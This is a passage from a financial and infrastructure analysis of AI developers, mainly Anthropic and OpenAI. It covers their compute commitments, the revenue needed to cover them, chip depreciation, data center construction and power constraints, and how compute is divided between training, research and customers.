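The cloud company reports a profit, but it has $7 billion less cash and no outside customer has paid for anything. Suppliers of chips, electricity and construction still receive real orders. Whether those orders can continue depends on what the developer earns from the capacity. If its customers pay it $18 billion, it can buy the next $10 billion of computing itself. If they pay $2 billion, it needs another investment, and the cloud company's shares in the developer may be worth very little.

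The 2023 deals in which Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic were almost completely circular. Anthropic used the two companies' money to buy cloud services, and Mint reports that its revenue that year was only $41 million, which could have paid for almost none of them.

By 2026 Anthropic's customers were paying it much more than its computing cost. Zinner puts compute and infrastructure at 55 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue, and over the first nine months revenue was about 1.8 times the compute bill. Some of that revenue came from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also sell Anthropic computing, so not all of it is independent demand. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including rival developers training their models on Claude's answers. Even with a tenth less revenue, Anthropic would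 have covered its compute bill comfortably.

Future payments depend more on suppliers' money, but most of the funding still has to come from customers and other investors. Google, Amazon and Broadcom have promised Anthropic up to $77 billion in the staged funding and notes. In November, a group including AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturers Micron and TSMC bought $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. The total of $103 billion is probably a little too high, because Google's promise can shrink by up to $10 billion if it bought shares in the offering. Even the full $103 billion is less than a quarter of the $451.6 billion that Anthropic has to pay by the end of 2030.

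Broadcom's notes deserve the most suspicion because Broadcom receives no cash when Anthropic pays rent with a note, so the payment is not evidence of demand for the computing. A large increase in Anthropic's use of the notes would be an early sign that revenue from its customers wasn't covering its costs.

### Whether the chips lose value before the debt is repaid

People who argue that the industry is in a bubble often say that chips become obsolete before their buyers have repaid the loans. Pilz and colleagues' trends for speed and hardware cost allow a rough test. They imply that each year a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before. If used chips have to match new ones on computation per dollar, they lose about 24 percent of their value annually.

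The table applies this to $100 of chips bought entirely with borrowed money at 8 percent interest, with equal yearly payments.

| Years after purchase | Value of the chips | Debt on a five-year loan | Debt on an eight-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $76 | $83 | $91 |
| 2 | $58 | $65 | $80 |
| 3 | $44 | $45 | $69 |
| 4 | $33 | $23 | $58 |
| 5 | $25 | Nothing | $45 |

With a five-year loan, the debt is slightly higher than the value of the chips for about three years and then falls below it. With an eight-year loan, the chips are never worth close to the full debt. The argument is therefore weak for Anthropic's five-year Broadcom leases if the loans behind them run about as long. It is stronger for any lender who assumed that chips will earn rent for seven or eight years.

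The replacement price is also only a guide. Old chips can still earn good rents when computing is scarce, as it was when Anthropic had to buy short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. In a glut, chips could sell for far less than the table suggests. A developer would also be most likely to default then, because other developers would have spare chips too. The guarantee would therefore cost Broadcom the most just as its own chip sales were falling.

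Finding a new tenant for Google's TPUs may be particularly hard. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA points out that fewer companies can use them than Nvidia's GPUs. The most likely takers are Google and the few developers already using TPUs, and they could insist on a low price.

Buildings last longer than chips, so a developer can be committed to a site after its chip leases end. Some of Anthropic's power arrangements last 20 years, while its chip leases last five. It will need about four sets of chips to use the power for the full term, and so far it has arranged financing for only the first. If it can't finance the next set, it will be paying for a site it can't use.

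### The revenue developers need

Waters (2026) argues in *Anthropic IPO* that the AI boom depends more on new investment than on customers. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's operations produced $6.57 billion of cash, while it raised $110.74 billion from investors and lenders. But Anthropic has mostly been raising money for future bills. By the end of June, it had raised $141.1 billion over its lifetime and still had $131.7 billion, according to thezvi. Its net loss of $104 billion for the nine months looks worse than it was, because about $94.3 billion of it came from the rising value of notes that convert into its shares, as Observer reports.

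Those bills will be much larger, and Anthropic's customers haven't committed to stay long enough for their spending to cover them. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June. That would cover about 15 percent of the $70.7 billion it owes suppliers in the year to September 2027. Anthropic is offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which would shift some of the risk to them.

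The number of customers makes a sudden collapse less likely. By the end of September, 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, compared with just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Annualized revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. But customers could leave at the same time if a rival released a better or cheaper model.

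A developer also has to pay for staff, sales and everything else besides computing. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, according to Infobae, so its total costs were about $17.5 billion, or 1.78 times its compute bill. If that ratio holds, the revenue it needs to break even is:

revenue needed = yearly compute payments × 1.78

OpenAI doesn't publish comparable costs, so the table uses Anthropic's ratio for both companies. OpenAI's yearly payment is the average it would owe if it had to pay the full value of its signed contracts.

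| | Yearly payments | Revenue needed | Latest annualized revenue | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $126 billion | $81 billion | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | $208 billion | $81 billion | 2.6 times |
| OpenAI | $114 billion | $203 billion | $50 billion | 4.1 times |

The estimates of the revenue Anthropic needs may be somewhat too high, because its other costs don't have to grow as fast as its compute bill. If those other costs stayed at about $31 billion a year, Anthropic would need revenue of $101 billion in the first period and $148 billion in the second. Its revenue would have to grow by about 27 to 45 percent a year to reach $148 billion to $208 billion by the middle of the second period. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, down from 144 percent in the second quarter.

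Anthropic's cash gives it time even if growth stops. Suppose annualized revenue stays at $81 billion until the end of 2030, other costs stay at $31 billion a year, and Anthropic signs no new contracts. Over those four and a quarter years:

$344 billion of revenue − $452 billion for compute − $130 billion of other costs = −$238 billion

Anthropic's cash and investments in September and its share sale in November add up to about $237 billion, so it would have almost nothing left by the end of 2030. If revenue instead fell by a quarter and stayed there, the money would run out around the beginning of 2030. Ending the SpaceX contract would make the money last longer, while the further TPU purchase, which isn't in these totals, would use it up sooner.

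A bubble that burst in 2027 would probably not bankrupt Anthropic that year, but the company could go bankrupt later if it keeps signing contracts that assume rapid growth. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners expects Anthropic to return to profit within one or two quarters and then lose money again.

There is more reason to doubt that OpenAI can pay, because it would need to increase its revenue about fourfold to pay for its signed contracts in full, and its growth has stalled. It may not owe the full amounts, but if it couldn't pay Oracle, Oracle would still have to repay its bondholders.

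## How contracted capacity gets built and powered

Rent on a new data center usually starts only when the capacity is ready, so anyone who has lent against that rent depends on the construction schedule. Published estimates of construction time vary, partly because they count from different starting points. TechSpot puts a typical build at 12 to 18 months. The sites that Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026), count from the purchase of the land and say a project can take more than four years. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts of data center construction.

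### From land to running chips

The company building a data center first needs land where local rules allow one. It then applies for building, water and air quality permits. Even a site on the grid normally needs an air permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute when they run. Meanwhile, the company asks the utility for a grid connection, and engineers study whether the existing lines and power plants can carry the load. If they can't, the utility has to build more first.

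The developer also has to order equipment early. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) gives approximate waits for the main electrical items. The table adds TechSpot's figure for the building.

| Step | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Batteries with their power electronics | 9–15 months |
| Building | 12–18 months |
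| Small gas turbines | 18–24 months |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 12–57 months |
| Main transformers | 36–52 months |
| Grid connection | 48–60 months |

Most of the waits in the table overlap, and the slowest one sets the opening date. If they ran one after another, even the shortest waits would add up to more than 11 years. Some steps still have to follow others. Technicians can't test a transformer before it arrives, and the chips can't run until the site has both power and cooling.

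Cooling equipment can also take many months to arrive. Resident's *Chiller Lead Times Now Set the Construction Calendar* (2026) describes owners reserving chillers, the machines that cool a site's water or air, before finishing their designs. Changing the racks after choosing a chiller can force expensive revisions. This is a drawback of Anthropic's strategy of securing buildings early and choosing chips later. Core Scientific, a site developer, had a related problem in Denton, Texas, where it had to redesign infrastructure partly because of changes to Nvidia's GB200 systems.

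Installing a data center's electrical and cooling equipment can take longer than putting up the building. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey site for Nebius, a neocloud, in four months. The shell went up very quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and the electrical and cooling work took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne finished the 50 megawatts in January or February 2026, after 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

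Anthropic has tried to shorten this stage. It helps design the data centers its partners build, and it buys cooling systems and other equipment itself so that operators can install them sooner, according to The Indian Express. But Fluidstack objected to some of Anthropic's designs because power fluctuations could have cut off the electricity and damaged equipment. The companies eventually found a solution.

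### Ways round a slow grid connection

Ghosh and colleagues propose opening a site in three phases. The site starts running after about 24 months on gas turbines and batteries, with no grid connection. By month 36, the developer has installed and tested the large transformer needed for the grid connection. Grid power arrives between months 48 and 60, and the developer keeps some of the turbines as backup. This schedule lets the chips start running two to three years before the grid connection is ready.

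The batteries are necessary because a training run doesn't draw steady power. Thousands of chips calculate at once, then pause together to exchange data or save their progress, so demand can swing within milliseconds. Gas turbines take seconds or longer to respond, while lithium-ion batteries respond in about a tenth of a second. Developers can also program the chips to change their power use more gradually.

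Anthropic has reportedly agreed to buy 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators from OnePower Solutions, a Texas company, for about $3.4 billion. The News International's *Anthropic secures major generator deal for AI data centers* dates the agreement to September 2026, says neither company has confirmed it, and doesn't name the sites. At a PUE of 1.2, the generators could support about 1.4 gigawatts of computers if they all ran at full power, but a site without a grid connection also needs spare generators.

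The price is low compared with the cost of waiting:

$3.4 billion ÷ 1.7 gigawatts = $2 billion per gigawatt

Fully equipped capacity rents for about $13 billion to $16 billion per gigawatt-year, or $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a month. If that rent reflects the value of the computing, the generators pay for themselves by bringing the capacity online about two months sooner. This estimate excludes fuel, installation and any new gas pipeline, but a developer that would otherwise wait several years could accept much higher costs.

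Another option is fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. The manufacturer Bloom Energy says it can deliver power in as little as 90 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Musk's SpaceX to use Bloom Energy Systems*. In November 2026 SpaceX applied for a permit to install about 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells at its Starbase site in Texas, where it has announced a $24 billion data center. At Epoch's price of about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, that would pay for only about 0.8 gigawatts, so the application probably covers later phases too.

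Generating power on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but brings other risks. The site still needs a gas supply and an air permit, and opponents can challenge either. In October a federal court allowed a lawsuit to proceed against xAI for allegedly running gas turbines at its Mississippi data center without the required permits, according to The National Law Review's *What We Are Reading*. Relying entirely on on-site power is also less common than the publicity suggests. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* reports that only 3 percent of the data centers due in 2026 planned to do so, based on research by Sightline Climate.

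A data center can sometimes get more grid power by agreeing to use less at busy times. Utilities build for the few hours when demand is highest, so they have capacity to spare the rest of the year. Ghosh and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a cloud facility cut its power use by 25 percent for three hours and still met its service guarantees. They also cite an analysis in which looser reliability guarantees gave new data centers 1.6 to 4.1 times as much power, with power still available 99.6 percent of the time, or all but about 35 hours a year. A developer could schedule research around those hours more easily than it could turn away customers. Anthropic has promised to reduce its power use at peak times.

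Converting a former cryptocurrency mine avoids much of the wait for a new grid connection, though the developer still has to install equipment suited to AI chips. Anthropic has also looked at old coal plants and factories. John Tough of Energize Capital, an investor in data center technology, described the approach as having to "scavenge the world to figure out where there's power lines."

Small sites can help only to a limited extent. Based on the earlier figures for Vera Rubin, each 50-megawatt site that Anthropic is now considering would hold about 11,600 GPUs. Anthropic would need 70 of these sites to add 3.5 gigawatts, and each would need its own permits, power supply and construction crew.

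### How much is running

Anthropic expected to have roughly 3.5 gigawatts during 2026, well under half of its announced capacity. Its deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and Nscale alone cover up to about 9 gigawatts.

Anthropic plans to double its capacity in 2027, which means adding about as much in one year as it has accumulated since it was founded. The data centers in Sightline's count that opened in 2025 totaled nearly 6 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). That count probably misses some sites, but Anthropic's plan is still very ambitious. Delays of a few months at several large sites would cause the company to miss its target.

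OpenAI's latest figures are clearer about planned capacity than operating capacity. Stargate had about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity in May 2026 and a target of 10, according to Quartz. Its Abilene campus can already supply about 824 megawatts to computers, around 5 percent of the 13 to 19 gigawatts that OpenAI appears to have signed for. The share of contracted capacity already operating must be higher, because OpenAI also uses other data centers, including Microsoft's.

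The table shows the largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), as of November. The figures cover the power available to computers and their network, excluding cooling. A dash means the site isn't among the three largest operating sites or the five largest planned ones.

| Site | Operating | Planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
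| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | – | – |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | – | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI) | – | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | – | 1,632 MW | 2028 |

Colossus 2 was the largest in September, with the same 946 megawatts. Abilene looks nearly complete. At Epoch's usual PUE of 1.4, its 824 megawatts correspond to about 1.15 gigawatts of site power, close to the 1.2 gigawatts originally planned. Oracle and OpenAI had considered expanding it to 2 gigawatts but gave up after long negotiations over financing and the timing of utility work, according to Boston 25 News' *Tech companies need more data centers*.

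### How Epoch estimates a site's power

AI data centers produce so much heat that most need large cooling units outside the building or on its roof. Researchers at Epoch AI look for these units in satellite images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and the fans on each. They have used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove.

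They calculate power in two steps:

computer power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

site power = computer power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead, which accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, lies between 1 and the peak PUE. For example, one Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the computers could use between about 175 and 210 megawatts.

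Permits often list the number and size of the backup generators, which provides a check on the images. If Epoch knows how many chips a site holds, it makes a more reliable estimate by multiplying that number by the power each chip needs. For Abilene, Epoch had six estimates of site power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

The method can still produce large errors. Epoch first estimated that a Fairwater building used 1.5 gigawatts, because it had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them. Epoch reports that about 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that factor gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so Colossus 2 or even Abilene could be the largest.

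Epoch's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 79 percent. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion. Its totals are therefore much better evidence of what companies are building than totals from announcements.

### One project on time and one late

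Microsoft announced its data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in May 2024. The data center is the first phase of Fairwater and has a capacity of 337.6 megawatts, according to CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*. While finishing the building, Microsoft said in *Made in Wisconsin* that the data center was on track to open in early 2026. Microsoft started up equipment in April, and the facility was fully operational by June 23 (Microsoft, 2026).

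This was roughly on time for Microsoft's own "early 2026" target, although the company described it as ahead of schedule. Microsoft credits nearly 10,000 construction workers. It also had the money to build without waiting for a tenant or a lender, and the site may have been easier to develop because Foxconn had already planned a factory there. The first phase is only about 15 percent of Fairwater's planned size, and Epoch found that Microsoft paused construction of the second phase in January 2025.

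Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico, is running late. Blue Owl Capital's Stack Infrastructure is building it for Oracle. The original schedule had construction starting in late 2025 and operations in late 2026. The campus was to generate all its own power from gas, so it needed air permits and a new pipeline.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Pipeline contract sets a start date of August 15, 2026 |
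| November 2025 | Developers apply for air permits for two gas power plants |
| December 2025 | State finds that one plant could emit more than twice its proposed limit |
| March 2026 | State land office refuses the pipeline's route; state delays the air permits to July |
| April 2026 | Oracle drops the turbines and applies to use Bloom fuel cells |
| May 2026 | Federal regulator orders a full review of the pipeline |
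| September 2026 | Oracle sends a force majeure notice; the pipeline's start date is now February 1, 2027 |

The developers had tried to keep each power plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. The fuel cells should emit about 37 tons, which largely solves that problem, but they can't run without the pipeline.

A company sends a force majeure notice to warn the other party that events outside its control may prevent it from meeting its obligations. Oracle's notice would let it delay payments if the site misses its 2028 target, but Oracle isn't trying to leave the lease, according to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026). Banks have lent $18 billion for the project, and interest accumulates whether or not the site has power. Some of those loans have traded at about 89 to 91 cents on the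 dollar, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ enerji duvarına çarptı*.

Oracle says the project is on schedule, but the schedule has changed. In June it expected to deliver the first capacity in the first half of 2027, while the September reports mention a 2028 target, possibly for the whole campus. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power until 2029. Their date may be too pessimistic if the pipeline opens in February, but the site also needs its new air permit. A decision was due by November 23, and the application was still under review in mid-November, according to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney's legal threats* (2026).

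### How common delays are

*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that developers planned to complete 140 projects totaling 16 gigawatts in 2026, and that Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of them to finish late. SynMax, which analyzes satellite images, estimated that 40 percent of sites may run late. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the companies building them deny it.

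Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's estimate is a poor guide to serious projects. They found more than 5 gigawatts under construction for the two largest hyperscalers alone, while Sightline counted only about 5 in total. They also think Sightline included many announcements that had no financing, equipment or grid agreement. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 moved by about 1 percent for sites that North American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for rented ones.

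SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in discrediting rival forecasts, but Sightline's figures do look inconsistent. If only 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction and a build takes at least a year, nearly 70 percent of the capacity should have missed 2026, well above Sightline's range. Sightline probably undercounted the capacity under construction.

Separating announced projects from contracted ones makes the two views easier to reconcile. In October 2026 the brokerage Bernstein judged only about 35 percent of the planned American data center pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. Most of the rest may never have had a customer. Contracted sites are more likely to open, but they can still be late. In December 2025 Oracle delayed several of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big tech struggles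 to deliver data centre promises*.

### Grid rules and who pays for upgrades

Texas is an example of why grid connections take so long. By April 2026, its grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Data centers made up at least 87 percent of the requests, or about 357 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the data center requests unrealistic, which leaves about 46 gigawatts. Engineers still have to study the unrealistic requests, which slows down the others.

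A state law, Senate Bill 6, now requires applicants to show that they control the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept mandatory cuts in power use at certain times. Speculative applications have begun to slow. The fee is trivial for a multibillion-dollar project, so the land requirement is probably the stronger deterrent.

On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules for connecting data centers and other large users or propose reforms, according to International Business Times UK. New rules won't help projects that need power soon. Ghosh and colleagues expect national reliability standards for large users to take until late 2027 or beyond, and they doubt that connections will become significantly faster within two or three years.

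Regulators also have to decide who pays for new lines and power plants. Utilities usually recover these costs from all their customers, so households may pay for equipment that a data center made necessary. They may keep paying for decades if the data center closes early or never opens. But a new line can also serve other customers, so it isn't always fair to charge the data center for all of it.

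In November 2026 a bill that would make data center developers bear more of the upgrade costs advanced in the Senate by 73 votes to 25, but its final passage was uncertain. Besides paying for its own grid connections, Anthropic has promised to bring new power plants online and, where it can't, to cover the increase in electricity prices that its demand causes. That increase will be hard to measure because fuel costs and other customers also affect prices.

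Local opposition is a separate obstacle. More than 1,000 American communities tried to restrict AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Financial Times research. Most of these attempts probably had little effect on capacity due soon. Maine's governor, for example, vetoed a statewide ban, and developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there anyway. Opposition can matter much more when a large project still needs permits, as with Project Jupiter.

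### Which input runs out first

Power is the most likely constraint on a new site. A developer can put up a building in 12 to 18 months but may wait four or five years for a grid connection. Gas turbines shorten the wait to about two years if the site can get fuel and permits. Sightline found that developers who had secured power and equipment early were bringing capacity online quickly, which suggests they could get enough chips and workers.

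Labor could become the main constraint on construction once a site has power. Allianz Research estimates that the United States lacks about 439,000 skilled construction workers, according to Boston 25 News. In upstate New York, TeraWulf had to compete for electricians with the Buffalo Bills' new stadium. TeraWulf and Anthropic asked the local union for names of electricians from other regions, though hiring them would make the project more expensive. Moving electricians between regions solved TeraWulf's problem but did not reduce the national shortage.

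The evidence for chips and memory is weaker. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* predicted that production at TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, could become a serious constraint that year. Nscale's contract with Anthropic also allows for a shortage of GPU systems. But AI companies are spending billions to secure memory, and the Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant warned in October that they could end up with more chips than their working data centers can use, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

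Power is probably the main limit on how much capacity can open from 2028 onward, but over the next year a shortage of chips or electricians could delay sites that already have power. If power were already the main limit everywhere, unused chips should be piling up and chip makers should be warning of weaker sales. Asa Fitch of the Wall Street Journal found it curious that chip makers weren't giving such warnings, but he suggested that they may not know how many of their chips are sitting idle.

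## How developers divide capacity between training, research and customers

Developers use much less of a site's capacity to train the next model than they use to run experiments, produce training data, and run models for customers and their own staff.

### Five uses for the same chips

The final training run produces the model that the developer releases. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Post-training then makes the model useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

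| Use | What the chips do | What the work needs |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Train one model for weeks or months | A very large number of closely linked chips |
| Experiments | Train and test many models, most of them small | Groups of chips of many sizes |
| Generating data | Run models to write training examples or attempt RL tasks | Small groups of chips, in almost any location |
| Internal use | Run models for the developer's staff | Small groups of chips and fairly quick answers |
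| Serving customers | Run models for paying and free users | Quick answers and spare capacity for busy hours |

Internal use has become important as models do more of the developers' programming. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic has not published how much compute this took.

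The boundaries between training, research and customer use aren't always clear. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it's debatable whether the computation behind the large model counts towards training the smaller one.

### Moving chips from one use to another

Anthropic manages its Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips as a single pool and assigns them wherever they are most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). In principle, the same chip can serve customer requests in the morning and run an experiment in the afternoon.

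Developers can most easily switch chips between serving customers and generating RL data, because the chips do almost the same work in both. Moving chips from a final training run to customers is also fairly easy, since a developer can divide a large cluster into many small groups that each run a copy of a model. Moving chips from customers to a final run is harder, because those chips must constantly exchange results, and scattered sites that serve customers well may be a poor place to train a large model.

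Developers have had to train across sites. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said the company trained GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025, on several clusters because no single one had enough compute (Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*). Training across sites is less efficient than using one, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and a very large run also ties up a developer's chips for months.

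Small sites are becoming more useful for training as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. A Vera Rubin GPU is about four times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so the 11,600 that fit into one of Anthropic's proposed 50-megawatt sites would equal about 47,000 H100s. Such a site could probably have trained GPT-4.5 by itself, though slowly, but would be too small for a much larger successor.

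Developers don't appear to publish how long it takes to switch chips from one use to another. Training programs regularly save their progress, so a developer can stop a run and resume it later without losing much work. Loading a different model onto chips that already have the right software probably takes minutes or hours. Adapting a program written for Nvidia GPUs to run on TPUs or Trainium can take engineers far longer. This gives Anthropic an advantage because it already uses all three.

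Developers can change how they divide their compute much more easily than they can change the total. Anthropic says its compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand" because it had bought most of it well in advance.

### Anthropic's split in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's filing gives its total spending on compute and its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. It doesn't give separate figures for training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware estimated their combined cost by subtracting the cost of revenue and the maximum possible cost of free access to Claude from the total.

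| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Disclosed |
| Cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 | Disclosed |
| Free access, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Estimated |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Inferred from the rest |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Calculated |

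The customers' share is an upper limit because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. Training, research and internal use therefore took at least 66 percent of the money in the first half of 2026, up from about 51 percent a year earlier.

Customers received a low share even though they wanted more. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It could have served more of that demand with chips it used for research. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in $6.84 of revenue, so giving up those sales was expensive. Anthropic evidently thought the research would be worth more later, or that it would lose its customers without the research.

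The split is by cost and may differ from the split by computation, because a dollar buys more computation on a cheap long-term contract than on an expensive short-term one, and Anthropic doesn't publish which uses get which chips. The first-half split also may not hold for later months. Compute cost Anthropic $9.86 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to the research firm Sacra. About $5 billion of that was for short-term compute, and Anthropic may have bought much of it to serve customers.

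### OpenAI's split in 2024

The most detailed breakdown of research spending is older and covers OpenAI. Epoch started with press reports of figures that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which brought research compute spending in 2024 to about $2 billion and total research and development spending, including training, to $5 billion.

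Epoch then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. For GPT-4.5 it used a simple product:

cost = number of GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour

The estimate assumed 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it into dollars. It estimated that all the final training runs together cost about $500 million, or roughly 10 percent of research and development spending. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for experiments, data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI didn't release.

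The $5 billion is uncertain because OpenAI's figures included a projection for the last quarter and Epoch had to guess how many years the research cost covered. If OpenAI had spread that cost over four years, the final runs would account for only 7 percent. On Epoch's main estimate, inference took 26 percent of OpenAI's compute spending. That figure excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 27 percent.

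The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had also published enough about most of their models for outsiders to estimate the training costs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) calculated the share of each company's research compute that went to final training runs.

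| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent. A company behind the frontier might also need fewer experiments because it can copy methods that leading developers have shown to work. Denain and Wu think MiniMax fits that explanation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

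Final runs account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments more often leave chips idle while developers wait between runs or fix errors. If final runs achieved 30 percent of the chips' peak speed and everything else achieved 15 percent, a developer that spent 10 percent of its money on final runs would do about 18 percent of its computation in them. RL narrows the gap because it uses chips inefficiently even in a final run. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on the chips they studied. For RL, they give 5 to 20 percent in the main text but only 1 to 10 percent in the appendix.

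If Anthropic's final runs took the same share as at these three companies, they would have accounted for about $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion of its $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. This is a rough estimate, because RL and the use of models to write code and run experiments have both grown since 2024. Spending has also changed. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly seven times what it spent in 2024.

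### Why GPT-5 was a smaller run than GPT-4.5

A developer with more capacity doesn't always use it for a larger final training run. Each GPT model up to GPT-4.5 used more training compute than the last. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about half a year after GPT-4.5, probably used less, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's projected spending on research compute nevertheless rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

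Epoch explains this by the arrival of reasoning models, which use RL to learn to work through a problem before answering. Until then, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new methods, a model could perform as well with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch illustrates the saving with round numbers:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
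|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and probably got a better result. But each RL experiment on a larger model needs more compute, and OpenAI didn't have enough good tasks to train on. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had little time to work on these problems. A smaller model was quicker to finish. It was also cheaper to run for customers, though Epoch doesn't know how much that mattered.

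Epoch expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months, and further growth would then noticeably increase the total compute for a training run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It also warned that a shortage of good data or RL tasks could hold training back even if developers had enough chips.

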